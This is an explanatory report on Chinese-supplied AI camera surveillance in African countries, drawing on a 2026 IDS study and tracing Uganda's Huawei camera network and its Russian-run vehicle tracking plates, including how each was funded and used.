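# AI surveillance in Uganda, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and Mozambique: when it was built, what it cost and how it was used

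## What the 2026 report studied and how a safe city system works

A safe city system is a package of networked street cameras, analysis software and a police command centre where officers watch camera feeds, receive alerts and search recordings. Sellers often call it a "smart city". Governments that buy one usually give crime, terrorism or traffic as the reason. Chinese companies have dominated the African market since 2015, according to ADF, a magazine that the US military's Africa Command publishes. That year, China launched its Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of its Belt and Road programme of lending and construction abroad. Uganda, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and Mozambique are all among the buyers. It is much harder to establish how their police use the cameras than to confirm the purchases.

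### The study and the people behind it

*Smart City Surveillance in Africa: Mapping Chinese AI Surveillance Across 11 Countries* is the most comprehensive survey of these systems. The Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a research institute in Brighton, England, published it on 12 March 2026. It covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi edited it. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* describes both men as IDS research fellows. However, the institute's press release, which appeared in IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), describes Roberts as an independent digital rights researcher and Wakabi as executive director of CIPESA, an organisation in Uganda that works on internet and technology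 policy. According to Biometric Update, George Soros's philanthropy, the Open Society Foundation, funded the survey.

Members of the African Digital Rights Network wrote the country studies. IDS convenes this network of 50 activists, analysts and academics from 20 African countries. Yosr Jouini, for instance, wrote the part on Algeria. Roberts had already worked on the wider subject with Mare, and their *Digital Surveillance in Africa* (2025) collected studies on surveillance and its effect on everyday life.

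The researchers used public accounts, contracts and court records. They found no spending figures for two of the 11 countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine, so the totals that iAfrica repeats, $2.1 billion and at least 35,000 cameras, are best read as minimums.

The researchers' central claim is that African governments have bought systems that can watch everyone in public, mostly from Chinese companies, without adequate laws to restrain their use. Governments have often used the systems against opposition politicians, journalists and peaceful protesters, and the researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems reduced crime or terrorism. Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* adds that Chinese firms supplied all 11 countries. Roberts accepts that watching terrorists and the most serious criminals can be in the public interest, but he objects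 to thousands of cameras recording people whom nobody suspects of anything.

The report comes from people with a position on its subject, some of them campaigners. That is no reason to dismiss it, but it is worth checking for each country which statements are based on records and which on reasonable suspicion.

### From the camera to the police officer

Governments tend to buy the whole system at once. In Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026), the researchers illustrate this with a $250 million loan from China Eximbank, a state bank, that the borrower must spend on cameras from Hikvision and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE, both telecommunications companies. A typical purchase is 2,000 to 5,000 cameras, and the seller usually adds training and technical support.

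The cameras film day and night and send their footage over cable or a mobile network. The system Huawei built in Lahore, Pakistan, for example, has some 8,000 cameras and a 4G wireless link, according to the Lowy Institute's *Belt Road means big data facial recognition too*. Software can analyse the footage inside the camera or on servers at the command centre. The police receive data on faces and vehicles as well as video. *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a summary of the IDS findings by the law firm CMS, describes this data as arriving in real time with a location attached.

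To recognise a face, the software first detects it, which means locating something face-shaped in the frame and cutting it out without identifying the person. A second program, for face recognition, then turns the cut-out image into a long list of numbers. Its designers trained it to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of two people. The police have already run this program on the photographs in their watchlist, the set of faces or plates for which they want an alert. The system compares the new list with each stored one and gives each pair a similarity score. If the best score passes a threshold, an alert appears in the command centre, typically with the street image next to the stored photograph.

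Someone has to choose that threshold. A low threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more strangers who look like them. Raising it flags fewer strangers but misses wanted people in bad light, at a steep angle or under a hat. No setting removes both errors, so it matters that an officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether they show the same person and whether to send a patrol. The software only proposes an identity, and a person should decide whether to stop or arrest someone.

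Number plate recognition works the same way but is easier, because plates are designed to be read. The software finds the plate, reads the characters and compares them with a list of wanted vehicles. It can also log the place and time of every plate it reads, whether or not the vehicle is wanted. The Cato Institute (2026), an American think tank hostile to this kind of policing, says the usual errors come from reading a zero as the letter O, special emblems, dirt, weather and poor light. One wrong character may produce somebody else's plate number. Even a correct reading identifies the car but not who was driving it.

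### Live matching and later search

Live matching compares people in the street with a watchlist prepared in advance, so the police must already know whom they are looking for. They can also search old recordings without a watchlist. After a demonstration, an officer can take an unknown face from the footage and search for it among stored photographs, or take a known face and search for every camera it passed in the previous weeks. The police can search only as far back as they have kept recordings.

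Linking cameras to a population register and keeping the data produces an accurate map of where a person goes, according to Heidi Swart, a journalist who researches surveillance, in ADF's *Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans' Freedoms* (2026). Police software can check footage against identity registers, driving licences and telephone records, according to ADF. Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* recorded that Ugandan police planned to connect their cameras with the revenue, identification and immigration agencies. This is probably the more serious of the two uses for a protester, because police can identify someone from stored footage and visit them a month after a march, even if they were on no list that day.

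Evidence that cameras can do this does not show that police use them this way. Swart says only that you "can enable" the cameras with face recognition, and EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* says that nearly 2,000 cameras in Kenya include facial recognition "capacity". A camera may be sharp enough for face recognition even though the police have never paid for the software, loaded a watchlist or put enough people in the command centre to deal with alerts. Showing use requires evidence such as a log of alerts, an official account of a particular match, or a prosecution that relied on one.

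People under the cameras can't see any of that. Jouini argues that in Algeria, where street protests drove political change in 2019 and 2021, the possibility that a camera could lead to an arrest keeps people at home, even when nobody can confirm that one has. Researchers call this a chilling effect, meaning that people give up lawful speech or protest because they fear being identified. Because the effect depends only on people believing that the software is on, a government could suppress a good deal of protest with face recognition that doesn't work or that it never switched on. Evidence of a chilling effect therefore doesn't show that anybody ran a face through the system.

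### A worked example of false alerts

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a city's cameras scan 1 million faces a day. The false match rate is 0.1%, so one in every thousand scans of people who are not on the watchlist sets off an alert. That produces about 1,000 false alerts a day. If an officer spends two minutes on each, checking them takes about 33 hours of work, or more than four eight-hour shifts.

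The share of alerts that are wrong depends on how many wanted people walk past. Suppose 10 do, once each, and the system recognises nine of them. The command centre then receives about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are right. An officer who acted on every alert would stop the wrong person more than 99 times in 100, even though the software is wrong about only one innocent passer-by in a thousand. Statisticians call this the base rate problem, in which even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than correct ones because so few of the people scanned are wanted.

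If *w* of *n* scans are of listed people, the chance of recognising a listed person is *h*, and the false match rate is *f*, then the share of alerts that are correct is hw / (hw + f(n − w)). The table applies this formula to other invented numbers, with *h* fixed at 90%.

| Invented scene | Scans | Scans of listed people | False match rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
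| City streets, one day | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| The same streets, better software | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| The same streets, no listed person passes | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| An opposition rally, activists on the watchlist | 20,000 | 200 | 0.1% | 20 | 180 | 90% |

Even with software ten times better, eleven out of twelve alerts on an ordinary day are wrong. At the rally, the software is the same as in the top row, but people on the list make up 1% of the crowd instead of one in 100,000, so nine alerts in ten are right. A system that is close to useless for finding a fugitive in a city can therefore be quite good at picking known activists out of a demonstration. Poor results against crime would not show that the cameras are harmless to the opposition, and where the police point them matters a lot.

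False alerts also increase with the size of the watchlist. The 0.1% above is the error rate for one scan against the whole list, but a manufacturer may instead quote the much smaller rate for comparing one face with one other face. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, an error rate of one in 10 million per comparison gives roughly 0.1% per scan, and doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts. At the same rate per comparison, searching a national register of 20 million people for a face from old footage would wrongly match two strangers on average, and one of them may live near the protest.

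### Cameras, vehicle trackers, phone data and spyware

The Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks* treats safe city systems as one of five categories of surveillance, alongside internet interception, mobile phone interception, social media surveillance and biometric identity systems. Accounts of surveillance in these countries often group several of these tools together.

Uganda's police cameras record whoever passes a fixed spot, while its Intelligent Transport Monitoring System (ITMS) puts trackable plates on vehicles and can follow them as they move. The two are separate projects. Huawei supplied the cameras. A Russia-based company manages the ITMS, according to JURIST's *HRW* (2023), a report on Human Rights Watch's criticism of the system. We can therefore learn very little about face recognition from a court ruling or complaint about the ITMS.

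Telephone companies also record which mast a phone connected to, when, and whom its owner called. Compulsory SIM card registration links each number to a name, so police can use these records to find a protester without a camera. In Mozambique, the government ordered such registration. Nhamirre, a researcher at the Institute for Security Studies, argues that neither parliament, the courts, civil society nor the press oversaw what the intelligence services did under that order.

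The mixing of camera systems with other kinds of surveillance is worst with spyware, software that secretly takes data from a phone, including private messages. Kisakye, writing in Uganda's *Observer*, describes a report on "smart city" projects by the campaign group Unwanted Witness. One of the report's notable cases is a claim that Huawei-assisted hacking in 2018 opened the WhatsApp and Skype accounts of the opposition leader Robert Kyagulanyi. Similarly, the Uganda entry in CMS's list of concerns about camera systems is about a company's technicians who reportedly helped to intercept opposition communications. If this happened, it was a serious abuse and is fair evidence about Huawei's staff and Uganda's security agencies, but not about the cameras, since a street camera can't open a WhatsApp account.

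The police do combine information from these tools in their files, though. An officer might locate a phone through its mast and then use a nearby camera to see who is carrying it. When an activist says "they tracked me", the explanation may be any of the four tools or an informer, and the activist usually can't tell which.

### Four grades of evidence

Accounts also differ in how firmly they state the same claim. The IDS release says critics of Zimbabwe's government "fear" that the authorities use face recognition to target them. Three weeks later, in the CIVICUS interview *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, Wakabi states as fact that Zimbabwe uses it to suppress dissent. The release presents the placing of cameras in opposition areas of Mozambique as a research finding, while Wakabi says only that this has "reportedly" happened. It helps to sort claims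 about the five countries into four grades according to the evidence behind them.

An official admission is a statement by the police, the government or the supplier about its own system. The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala* reports that Uganda's police spokesman, Fred Enanga, said the new cameras were already changing policing, "with facial recognition and artificial intelligence". His statement shows that the police claimed to have the software running. But officials have reasons to boast, since a police force that has just spent a great deal of money wants the public to think the cameras work. The statement is also general and does not name anyone the software identified.

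A documented case is a particular event with a record that ties the system to it, such as a court exhibit, an alert log or a police file. This is the strongest grade of evidence that a system was used, but there are few such cases. The IDS researchers found in court records that surveillance footage had secured few prosecutions. Political surveillance would leave even fewer records, because someone whom the police follow but never charge does not appear in a court file, so a lack of documented cases is weak evidence that a system was not used.

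People who make allegations under their own names can be questioned and take a risk by speaking. Ingrid Turinawe of the Forum for Democratic Change, then Uganda's largest opposition party, called the cameras "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us" in BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). Opposition leaders were then worried about what the police might do before the 2021 election, so her words are partly a prediction. Such testimony is good evidence of fear and, when the speaker was the one arrested, of the arrest. It is much weaker evidence of how the police found the speaker.

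Inference from camera locations is the weakest grade of evidence. The claim that Mozambique's cameras have a political purpose is based on their being in places where the opposition is strong. That may be their purpose, but a crowded district may have both many opposition voters and many robberies, and a police force with honest motives would put cameras there too. Testing the claim would require a map of all the cameras, with crime figures and election results for the same streets, to see whether camera locations match opposition support more closely than crime.

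## Uganda: the police camera network

In November 2020, two and a half years after the government signed its contract with Huawei, Uganda's police said publicly that they had used face recognition to look for protesters. They did not say how many people the software found.

### The killings, the plan and the contract

In 2007, long before Huawei's cameras, the government put up police cameras in Kampala for a Commonwealth summit, at junctions on the roads the delegates used. According to Unwanted Witness' *Surveillance State* (2022), there were doubts about whether they worked.

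A series of murders led to demand for more cameras. The dead included Joan Kagezi, a senior prosecutor; Major Muhammad Kiggundu; and Andrew Felix Kaweesi, an assistant inspector general who had been the police spokesman, according to Daily Monitor's *President Museveni's 11-point security measures* (2021). The killers often came on motorcycles and got away. On 8 June 2018, gunmen shot dead Ibrahim Abiriga, the MP for Arua Municipality, and his brother.

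Twelve days later President Yoweri Museveni, who has ruled since 1986, brought Parliament a nine-point security plan. He wanted police to "fingerprint" every legal gun so that they could match a bullet to the gun's owner, and he wanted every car and motorcycle to carry an electronic number plate. He also proposed illuminated numbers on motorcyclists' helmets, a DNA bank, drones to follow suspects and tighter scrutiny of social media. The official summary, Parliament of Uganda's *Museveni outlines strategy to end insecurity* (2018), does not mention cameras, but Daily Monitor's *Museveni orders fingerprinting of all guns* reported that his measures included cameras on all roads, streets and highways. Gavin, an Africa specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, counted ten points in the plan rather than nine, and Daily Monitor later counted eleven.

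The government signed the Huawei contract, for $120,259,686.83, on 28 May 2018, according to PML Daily's *Parliament approves UGX389b loan for CCTV cameras* (2019). That was 11 days before Abiriga's murder and more than three weeks before the president's speech, so the 2018 plan can't have prompted the purchase, although it gave the project publicity and urgency. Museveni had already called for cameras in major towns and along highways in his 2017 state of the nation address, after earlier murders, and Parliament voted 60 billion shillings to start the work. Unwanted Witness converts this to more than $200 million, but at the exchange rate in the later loan papers it is about $16 million.

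Some accounts date the purchase a year later. For example, Human Rights Watch's *Uganda rights concerns over license plate tracking* (2023) puts it in 2019, when Parliament approved most of the money.

### How Uganda paid for it

The junior finance minister, David Bahati, asked Parliament in September 2018 for permission to borrow $104 million from Standard Chartered Bank. The government would add $22 million of its own, for a total of $126.2 million, according to Parliament of Uganda's *Gov’t to borrow US$104 million for cameras* (2018). This total, rounded to $126 million, appears in nearly every later account and is about $6 million more than the Huawei contract. The difference presumably went on costs outside that contract.

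By then, another murder, that of former district police commander Muhammad Kirumira, had strengthened the government's case. But the opposition MP Nathan Nandala Mafabi was urging colleagues to reject the loan, according to Nile Post's *Gov’t seeks to borrow 104 million dollars from Standard Chartered Bank* (2018).

The British bank Standard Chartered led a group of private lenders, according to Daily Monitor's *Government to borrow Shs400b for CCTV camera project*. Chinese state banks usually lend the money for Chinese equipment. The request to Parliament already named Huawei as the contractor. Unwanted Witness found in ministerial documents that Huawei had also chosen the insurer, China Export and Credit Insurance Corporation, at a cost of $9.2 million. Export credit insurance normally protects the lender if the borrower fails to pay, so this Chinese state company probably carried much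 of the risk of the British-led loan.

The loan's terms were poor. Uganda had 12 years to repay at 8% interest, including a three-year grace period, and also had to pay an 8% insurance premium and commitment, agency and upfront fees. If Uganda pays interest from the start and repays the principal in nine equal yearly instalments after the grace period, the interest alone comes to about $67 million, nearly two-thirds of what it borrowed. Parliament's Committee on National Economy warned that the loan was too expensive.

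Parliament approved it anyway in April 2019. Obiga Kania, the junior internal affairs minister, told MPs that cameras would cut the cost of investigating a case from 5 million shillings to 2 million. With 100,000 cases a year, he said, Uganda would save 200 billion shillings annually. Saving 3 million shillings on each of those cases would actually come to 300 billion, and both totals assume that cameras would help with every case, including crimes committed indoors or in villages without cameras.

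MPs voted for the money without having read the contract. The MPs Unwanted Witness interviewed said that Parliament had never had access to it, and the group concluded that the government had bypassed its normal procurement rules. Unwanted Witness campaigns against the system and doesn't name most of the people it spoke to, but the MPs' account fits Privacy International's finding that the contract's details were secret and its legality unclear. The price is now public, but without the contract, nobody outside the government can check which software Uganda bought, who maintains it, or whether Huawei's staff keep any access to it.

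### From Kampala to the other towns

Huawei began with greater Kampala, where work started in July 2018. The first 900 cameras arrived that August. Radio Sapientia (2019) reported that by the time of the vote in April 2019, workers had installed 1,756 of a planned 3,233 cameras, but 446 of them had no power. The remaining 1,310 matches the number of working cameras given in Parliament of Uganda's *Parliament passes loan for CCTV network expansion*, though that page lists 1,726 as installed, probably by mistake. Allan Ssewanyana, an opposition MP, asked whether it made sense to take on 12 years of debt for cameras that might not work. Annet Nyakecho, an independent who liked the project, wanted a proper plan for maintaining them.

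The government promised to finish installing the Kampala cameras by August 2019. That month, about 2,500 cameras were up, and police said the work was 85% complete. The second phase, covering other municipalities, major towns, highways and border posts, began in January 2020.

| Date of count | Area | Cameras installed | Cameras planned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Greater Kampala | 1,756 (1,310 working) | 3,233 | Radio Sapientia |
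| August 2019 | Greater Kampala | about 2,500 | 3,200 | BusinessLIVE |
| June 2021 | Greater Kampala | about 3,200 | not given | Daily Monitor |
| January 2022 | Greater Kampala | 3,233 | 3,233 | Unwanted Witness |
| January 2022 | Other towns, highways and borders | 2,319 | about 2,800, if "83% coverage" refers to cameras | Unwanted Witness |

The two counts from January 2022 add up to 5,552 cameras. Coverage of the IDS report says about 5,000, which is close enough to be a rounded count of the same network. It may also be a count of connected cameras. In the second phase, 500 cameras had yet to be linked to the national data network and another 76 in municipalities had no link. Subtracting those leaves 4,976, though the match could be a coincidence.

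Kisakye, describing a later Unwanted Witness report, writes that the $126 million paid for 1,800 cameras linked to a national police command centre. That is far fewer than the 3,233 Unwanted Witness had counted in Kampala alone three years earlier. Huawei describes its Nairobi system in almost the same way, with at least 1,800 cameras and a national police command centre, so somebody has probably mixed up the two capitals.

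Officers at the national command centre could view only 740 of the second phase's 2,319 cameras. Another 576 had no connection. Unwanted Witness doesn't account for the remaining 1,000 or so, which local police stations may have watched. A third phase, for the rest of the country, was due to start in May 2021, but Unwanted Witness could not establish whether it had.

### What the command centres can do

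The loan paid for a main command centre, regional and mobile centres, and a communications system to connect them. Each of the 18 police divisions in greater Kampala has its own control centre. By November 2020, the network had 83 monitoring centres with 522 operators and 50 commanders, according to figures Museveni posted on Twitter. AI Incident Database's *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), a copy of an article from the news site Quartz Africa, reports these figures.

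If the operators work in three eight-hour shifts, about 174 are on duty at any moment, or roughly two in each centre. Even if all of them watched only Kampala's 3,233 cameras, each would have about 19 to monitor. Nobody can watch 19 street scenes properly for eight hours, so most of what the cameras film must go unseen unless the software raises an alert or a detective checks the footage later.

According to Quartz Africa, the system can recognise faces, check number plates and monitor social media. Social media monitoring needs separate software because it doesn't use cameras.

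Of the agencies that police planned to connect to the network, the identification authority matters most for face recognition, because Uganda photographs every citizen who registers for a national identity card. Access to those photographs would let police try to identify nearly any adult on a recording, rather than search only the photographs they had gathered themselves, which might be mostly of people they had arrested before. Quartz Africa described the connections as a plan in late 2020, and there is no public confirmation that police completed them.

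Officers may also misuse the recordings for money. Unwanted Witness cites press reports that police have traded in personal data, including an article about the sale of camera footage to criminals. These allegations are second-hand, but poorly paid officers with access to a valuable database are an obvious risk. Ugandan police officers started on about $150 a month in 2019, according to BusinessLIVE.

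### The arrests of November 2020

On 18 November 2020, police arrested Robert Kyagulanyi, the singer and presidential candidate known as Bobi Wine, while he was campaigning in eastern Uganda. Two days of protests and riots followed in Kampala and elsewhere. Police soon reported 45 deaths. *Uganda 2020*, a human rights summary of the year, gives a toll of 54 and attributes most of the deaths in unrest during the campaign to shooting by police and other security forces.

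The security agencies turned to the cameras at once, promising on 19 November to track down people who had burned tyres in the road, looted shops, or undressed women for wearing yellow, the ruling party's colour. Most of the violence had happened within reach of a camera, according to Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020), and officers would make arrests after reviewing the recorded footage. The agencies had also sent out plain-clothes officers to find the ringleaders, and protesters already in custody were helping them to identify others.

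The police spokesman Fred Enanga made the original statement at a briefing in Kampala that Sunday, 22 November. Police had arrested 836 people over the riots and charged 362 of them, and courts had remanded 330 in custody. New Vision's *Over 800 held as police intensifies hunt for rioters* quotes him as saying that detectives were using "widespread CCTV technology, both public and private, licence plate readers and facial recognition". *Statement on violence, excessive use of force*, by HURIPEC, a human rights centre at Makerere University, repeats the police totals and adds that 32 of those charged got bail.

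The spokesman's statement is good evidence that police used the cameras against people in a political protest. He made it on the record four days after the unrest began, while the operation was still under way. He had little reason to invent it, although he may have hoped to scare people out of protesting again.

His statement doesn't show how many of the 836 the cameras helped to find. Police must have caught some of them in the street during the riots, and informers and prisoners led them to others. His reference to "private" cameras means that detectives also collected footage from shops and offices, separate from the Huawei system. Enanga didn't distinguish between face recognition software and an officer recognising somebody on a screen, and he described no particular match. The evidence supports Quartz Africa's version, that the Huawei cameras helped police to find some of the 836,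 but little more.

By early December, the number of arrests had passed 1,000, and The Observer's *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020) attributed all of them to Huawei's face recognition. Nothing the police said supports that. The Observer also quoted an unnamed Huawei official, who said that the company had only supplied the technology and had "no part in the on-going crackdown". A source told Quartz Africa that Huawei staff were still in Uganda at the time, installing equipment. The two accounts are compatible, since the staff could have been installing cameras without helping the police search recordings.

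Human Rights Watch documented arbitrary arrests and unlawful detention among people whom the authorities accused of joining these protests. The police presented all 836 people as suspects in a riot. Some had probably committed crimes such as looting or assault, and most police forces would use footage to find looters. But a search for everyone who appears in a recording of a protest will also identify people who only marched.

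The police acted much faster in the November 2020 operation than they had after an ordinary crime four years earlier. In May 2016, robbers killed a guard at the office of a Ugandan rights group, the Human Rights Awareness and Promotion Forum, and stole its computers. The group gave the police video of the robbers from its own camera, and months later heard that the case file was lost. In a 2019 Reuters report that BusinessLIVE published, Adrian Jjuuko, who ran the group, said that cameras would change nothing without the political will to investigate. One lost file proves little about a whole police force, but the contrast with November 2020, when that will existed, suggests that what police choose to investigate limits the system at least as much as its technology does.

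Police said less about their own officers' conduct. If most of the violence took place within range of cameras, the cameras probably also recorded some of the shootings. When journalists at the same briefing asked Enanga whether police had arrested any officers for shooting unarmed civilians, he didn't answer and instead listed the situations in which an officer may open fire.

The opposition has a similar complaint about Rita Nabukenya, a supporter of Kyagulanyi who died in 2020. It says police refused to release the camera footage of her death. A refusal like that is evidence that the police alone control recordings that might clear or incriminate their own officers, but it doesn't show that anyone used the cameras to follow her.

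Opposition politicians also say that cameras surround Kyagulanyi's home. Police may be using them to watch who visits him, which a few cameras at his gate could do without face recognition. The cameras may also be there only because he lives in greater Kampala, where police have installed more than 3,000. Rights groups cited by Quartz Africa say police have used footage to monitor opposition rallies since 2019, and activists quoted in DW's *Who benefits from China's surveillance technology* (2023) say the government watches the opposition through the cameras. These broader claims are plausible given the 2020 admission, but neither report names a target or documents a particular operation.

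### The Wall Street Journal's account of Bobi Wine's phone

The best-known accusation against Huawei in Uganda concerns encrypted messages rather than the camera network. In August 2019, Joe Parkinson, Nicholas Bariyo and Josh Chin reported in the Wall Street Journal that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan intelligence officials get into Kyagulanyi's encrypted messages. The officials learned of a concert where opposition figures planned to make surprise speeches. Police swarmed the venue and arrested him and dozens of his supporters.

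Huawei told Reuters, whose report BusinessLIVE carried, that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate", and that its code of conduct forbids employees to compromise customers' or users' data or privacy or to break the law. This is a general reply, and the code does not rule out that an employee broke it by helping a client's spies. ICTworks' *PRC Influence on Uganda Digital Rights* (2024), a policy brief on China's role in the country, adds that there was no evidence that the Chinese government directed the technicians.

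This account comes from a detailed investigation by a major newspaper. The company denies it, and no court has tested it in public. It concerns a phone rather than the cameras, but it is still relevant to the camera network. Huawei's staff had continuing work with Uganda's security agencies, and if some of them were willing to help with a phone, assurances that they only install cameras are less credible.

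The story has nevertheless become the standard example of how Uganda uses its safe city system, as in the CMS summary of the IDS findings. Enanga's November 2020 statement would be a better example because it is about the cameras themselves and comes from the police, who operate them.

### The cameras since 2021

The clearest case of the cameras helping police investigate a crime is the June 2021 attack on General Katumba Wamala, then the minister of works and transport. Four gunmen on motorcycles ambushed him in a Kampala suburb and fired 56 bullets into his car, wounding him and killing his daughter and his driver. The gunmen had covered their number plates, so plate recognition would not have helped. Katumba told MPs in October 2026 that camera footage had helped police identify the attackers (Kimathi, 2026, *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight*). The suspects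 are now on trial.

This comes close to a documented case, because it involves a particular crime, named victims and a court. However, the public evidence is the word of a victim who is also a member of the government, and he mentioned footage, not face recognition. The trial record should show what the cameras contributed and whether the suspects' lawyers dispute it. Police also had strong reason to put unusual effort into finding men who had shot a general.

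Ugandans voted again in January 2026. Before the election, Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda's expanding digital surveillance* reported fears that the authorities would use the country's surveillance systems, including the Huawei cameras, against journalists and human rights defenders. No police statement like Enanga's is known from this campaign, nor is any prosecution of a protester that relied on a face match. This is weak evidence that the police held back, because the public learned of the cameras' use in 2020 only when a spokesman chose to mention it. The police also had more cameras than in 2020 and no new reason not to use them.

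Parliament heard about the state of the network in October 2026, at the same hearing where Katumba spoke. The hearing was about the ITMS, the separate project for trackable number plates. Kahinda Otafiire, a former internal affairs minister, called that project useless but said that the Huawei cameras worked. He admitted that some were out of order, which he blamed on "a technical problem", but did not say how many. His praise deserves some caution because the police cameras belonged to the ministry he used to run.

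Katumba told the same MPs that he wasn't sure whether anybody had connected the cameras to the number plate system. He was works minister when the government announced the number plate deal in July 2021.

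## Uganda: trackable number plates

Uganda's second surveillance system, the Intelligent Transport Monitoring System (ITMS), tracks vehicles using devices fitted to them. In October 2026, police used it to find MPs' vehicles while the MPs watched. The public therefore has better evidence that the trackers work than that the face recognition works.

### The contract with a small Russian company

According to *Russian firm JSC tables agreement for digital number plates* (Ochwo, 2026), the government signed the agreement on 23 July 2021 with Joint Stock Company Global Security, a private company registered in Russia. The company and the government run the system together for ten years, and then the company hands it over to the government.

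According to Yunus Kakande, the top civil servant in the president's office, President Museveni told MPs that a Russian had approached him and shown him software for catching criminals (allAfrica, *Uganda*, 2026, republished from Kampala's Independent). Daily Monitor reported that the company got the project through a presidential directive, without open bidding.

The company was an odd choice for a national tracking system. Daily Monitor's *Firm behind Uganda 'digital' car plates linked to Russian military* found no country where it had built a similar system. It had mostly been a military subcontractor, and its products included bulletproof shields and frames that help soldiers carry heavy loads. Its latest filings showed 12 employees and revenue of $500,000 in 2021. The Ugandan project required it to invest $257 million, about 500 times its 2021 revenue.

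The company recovers its money from motorists. It receives plate fees directly and was also to receive 80% of the revenue from traffic fines, according to *Minister* (Serugo, 2026). The contract anticipated revenue of $996 million, more than half of it from fines, according to *MPs Rejected Russian Firm Cashing in on Controversial EPS Fines* (Odongo, 2025). The ten-year business plan therefore depended on motorists continuing to commit traffic offences.

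### What the vehicles carry

Published descriptions of the device differ. In 2023, Human Rights Watch described a unit with a SIM card, attached to the plate, that would report the vehicle's location over the mobile network. Pulitzer Center's *How Uganda’s Digital Number Plates Became Spy Tools* (2025), an investigation by The Independent, described plates with a QR code and an RFID chip, a radio tag that responds to a signal from a nearby reader. The reporters tried to visit the factory but could not find it or get access.

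Evidence from the 2026 parliamentary inquiry strongly suggests that the plate itself does not track the vehicle. Parliament's records list a tracker, a SIM chip and Bluetooth beacons in the kit alongside the plates, according to an opinion article on allAfrica that favours the project. Mwine Mpaka, who chairs the committee running the inquiry, said that a separate GPS tracker, not the plate, does the tracking, according to The Observer's *Digital plates* (2026). The plate may well contain an RFID chip too, since a vehicle can carry both. These parts reveal very different amounts of information about a vehicle's movements.

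| Part | How it generally works | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| GPS tracker with a SIM | Calculates its position from satellite signals and sends it over the mobile network | The vehicle's position wherever there is coverage, and its past journeys if somebody stores the reports |
| RFID chip | Answers a radio reader, usually within several metres | That the plate passed a particular reader at a particular time |
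| QR code | A phone or camera scans it at close range | The vehicle's identity at the place of the check |
| Bluetooth beacon | Broadcasts a short-range signal | That the beacon is close to a receiver, such as the tracker |

The Independent's investigation attributed real-time tracking to the RFID chips, but the chips could provide it only if the government put readers along every road. A tracker with a SIM needs no roadside equipment.

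Kahinda Otafiire, the former internal affairs minister, told MPs about his own test of the system. Somebody took the plates off a vehicle in Kololo, a district of Kampala, and brought them to his office on Jinja Road, but he said the system still showed the vehicle in Kololo (Parliament of Uganda, 2026). A tracker separate from the plates should do this, and it would help police find a stolen car whose thief had changed the plates, though Otafiire presented it as a failure. If he is right that motorists can remove the tracker, that is a more serious weakness.

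The Bluetooth beacons may be meant to detect tampering, because a beacon inside a plate would go out of the tracker's range if someone took the plate away. Jim Muhwezi, the security minister at the time of the launch, had promised an alert for tampering with plates.

### The rollout and the suspended fines

The company was due to start on 1 July 2023 but could not supply any plates by then. The government launched the system on 1 November 2023 with its own vehicles. It scheduled private motorcycles for November 2024 and other private vehicles for January 2025, according to *Rollout of the Intelligent Transport Monitoring System(ITMS)* from Uganda's Office of the President.

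Replacing an old plate costs 50,000 shillings (about $13) for a motorcycle and 150,000 for a car. Plates for a newly registered vehicle cost 714,300 shillings (about $190), compared with 137,000 for the old plates.

The Independent's investigation reported 27,000 installations in July 2025. This is probably the number for that month rather than a running total, because by 30 September 2026 the company had counted more than 470,000 installed plates. The number of vehicles may be lower, since a car normally has two plates. The company had hoped to make up to a million plates in 2026, according to The Observer's *ITMS has partnered with Spiro to accelerate number plate registration*. Its factory can produce 50,000 kits a month, or 600,000 a year.

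The automatic fines began in June 2025 under the Express Penalty Scheme. Drivers who exceeded 30 km/h in the city faced fines of up to 200,000 shillings, more than it costs to replace a car's plates. One motorist told Odongo that he got a ticket for passing a red light while a traffic officer was waving him through. The government suspended the scheme after about a week of public anger.

The fines were still suspended in July 2026, according to Sanyu FM's *EPS Suspension Delaying Full Digital Number Plate Migration* (2026). They were meant to pay for replacing old plates, so the suspension has also slowed the spread of the trackers. Drivers' objections to speeding tickets have probably limited vehicle tracking in Uganda more than objections to surveillance have.

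### How the trackers and the cameras fit together

Police run ITMS from the command centre at Naguru in Kampala, where they also watch the Huawei cameras. They can match records from the two systems by plate number. If a camera logs a car at a junction, police can find the owner's name in the vehicle register and use the tracker's stored reports to see where the car came from and where it went next. They can also use the tracker's route to find which cameras the car passed, then check the footage, which may show who was driving.

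It isn't clear how much of this happens automatically. The works ministry's spokeswoman, Susan Kataike, told Human Rights Watch that ITMS would have its own cameras for plates, faces and traffic density to "complement" the police network. Otafiire said he had resisted the project partly because Russian equipment might not work with Chinese cameras. If the two are incompatible, police may lack automatic alerts that combine both systems, but an officer can still follow one person by copying a plate number from one screen to the other.

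If police keep the trackers' reports, they could search them by place, which is more powerful than searching for a particular car. They could list every vehicle that was near a murder when it happened, or near an opposition meeting. Brian Byaruhanga of CIPESA, the Ugandan technology policy group, told The Independent that tracking could reveal meeting points and "map networks" of people. He also worried that the government would link the records to tax, national identity and telephone numbers.

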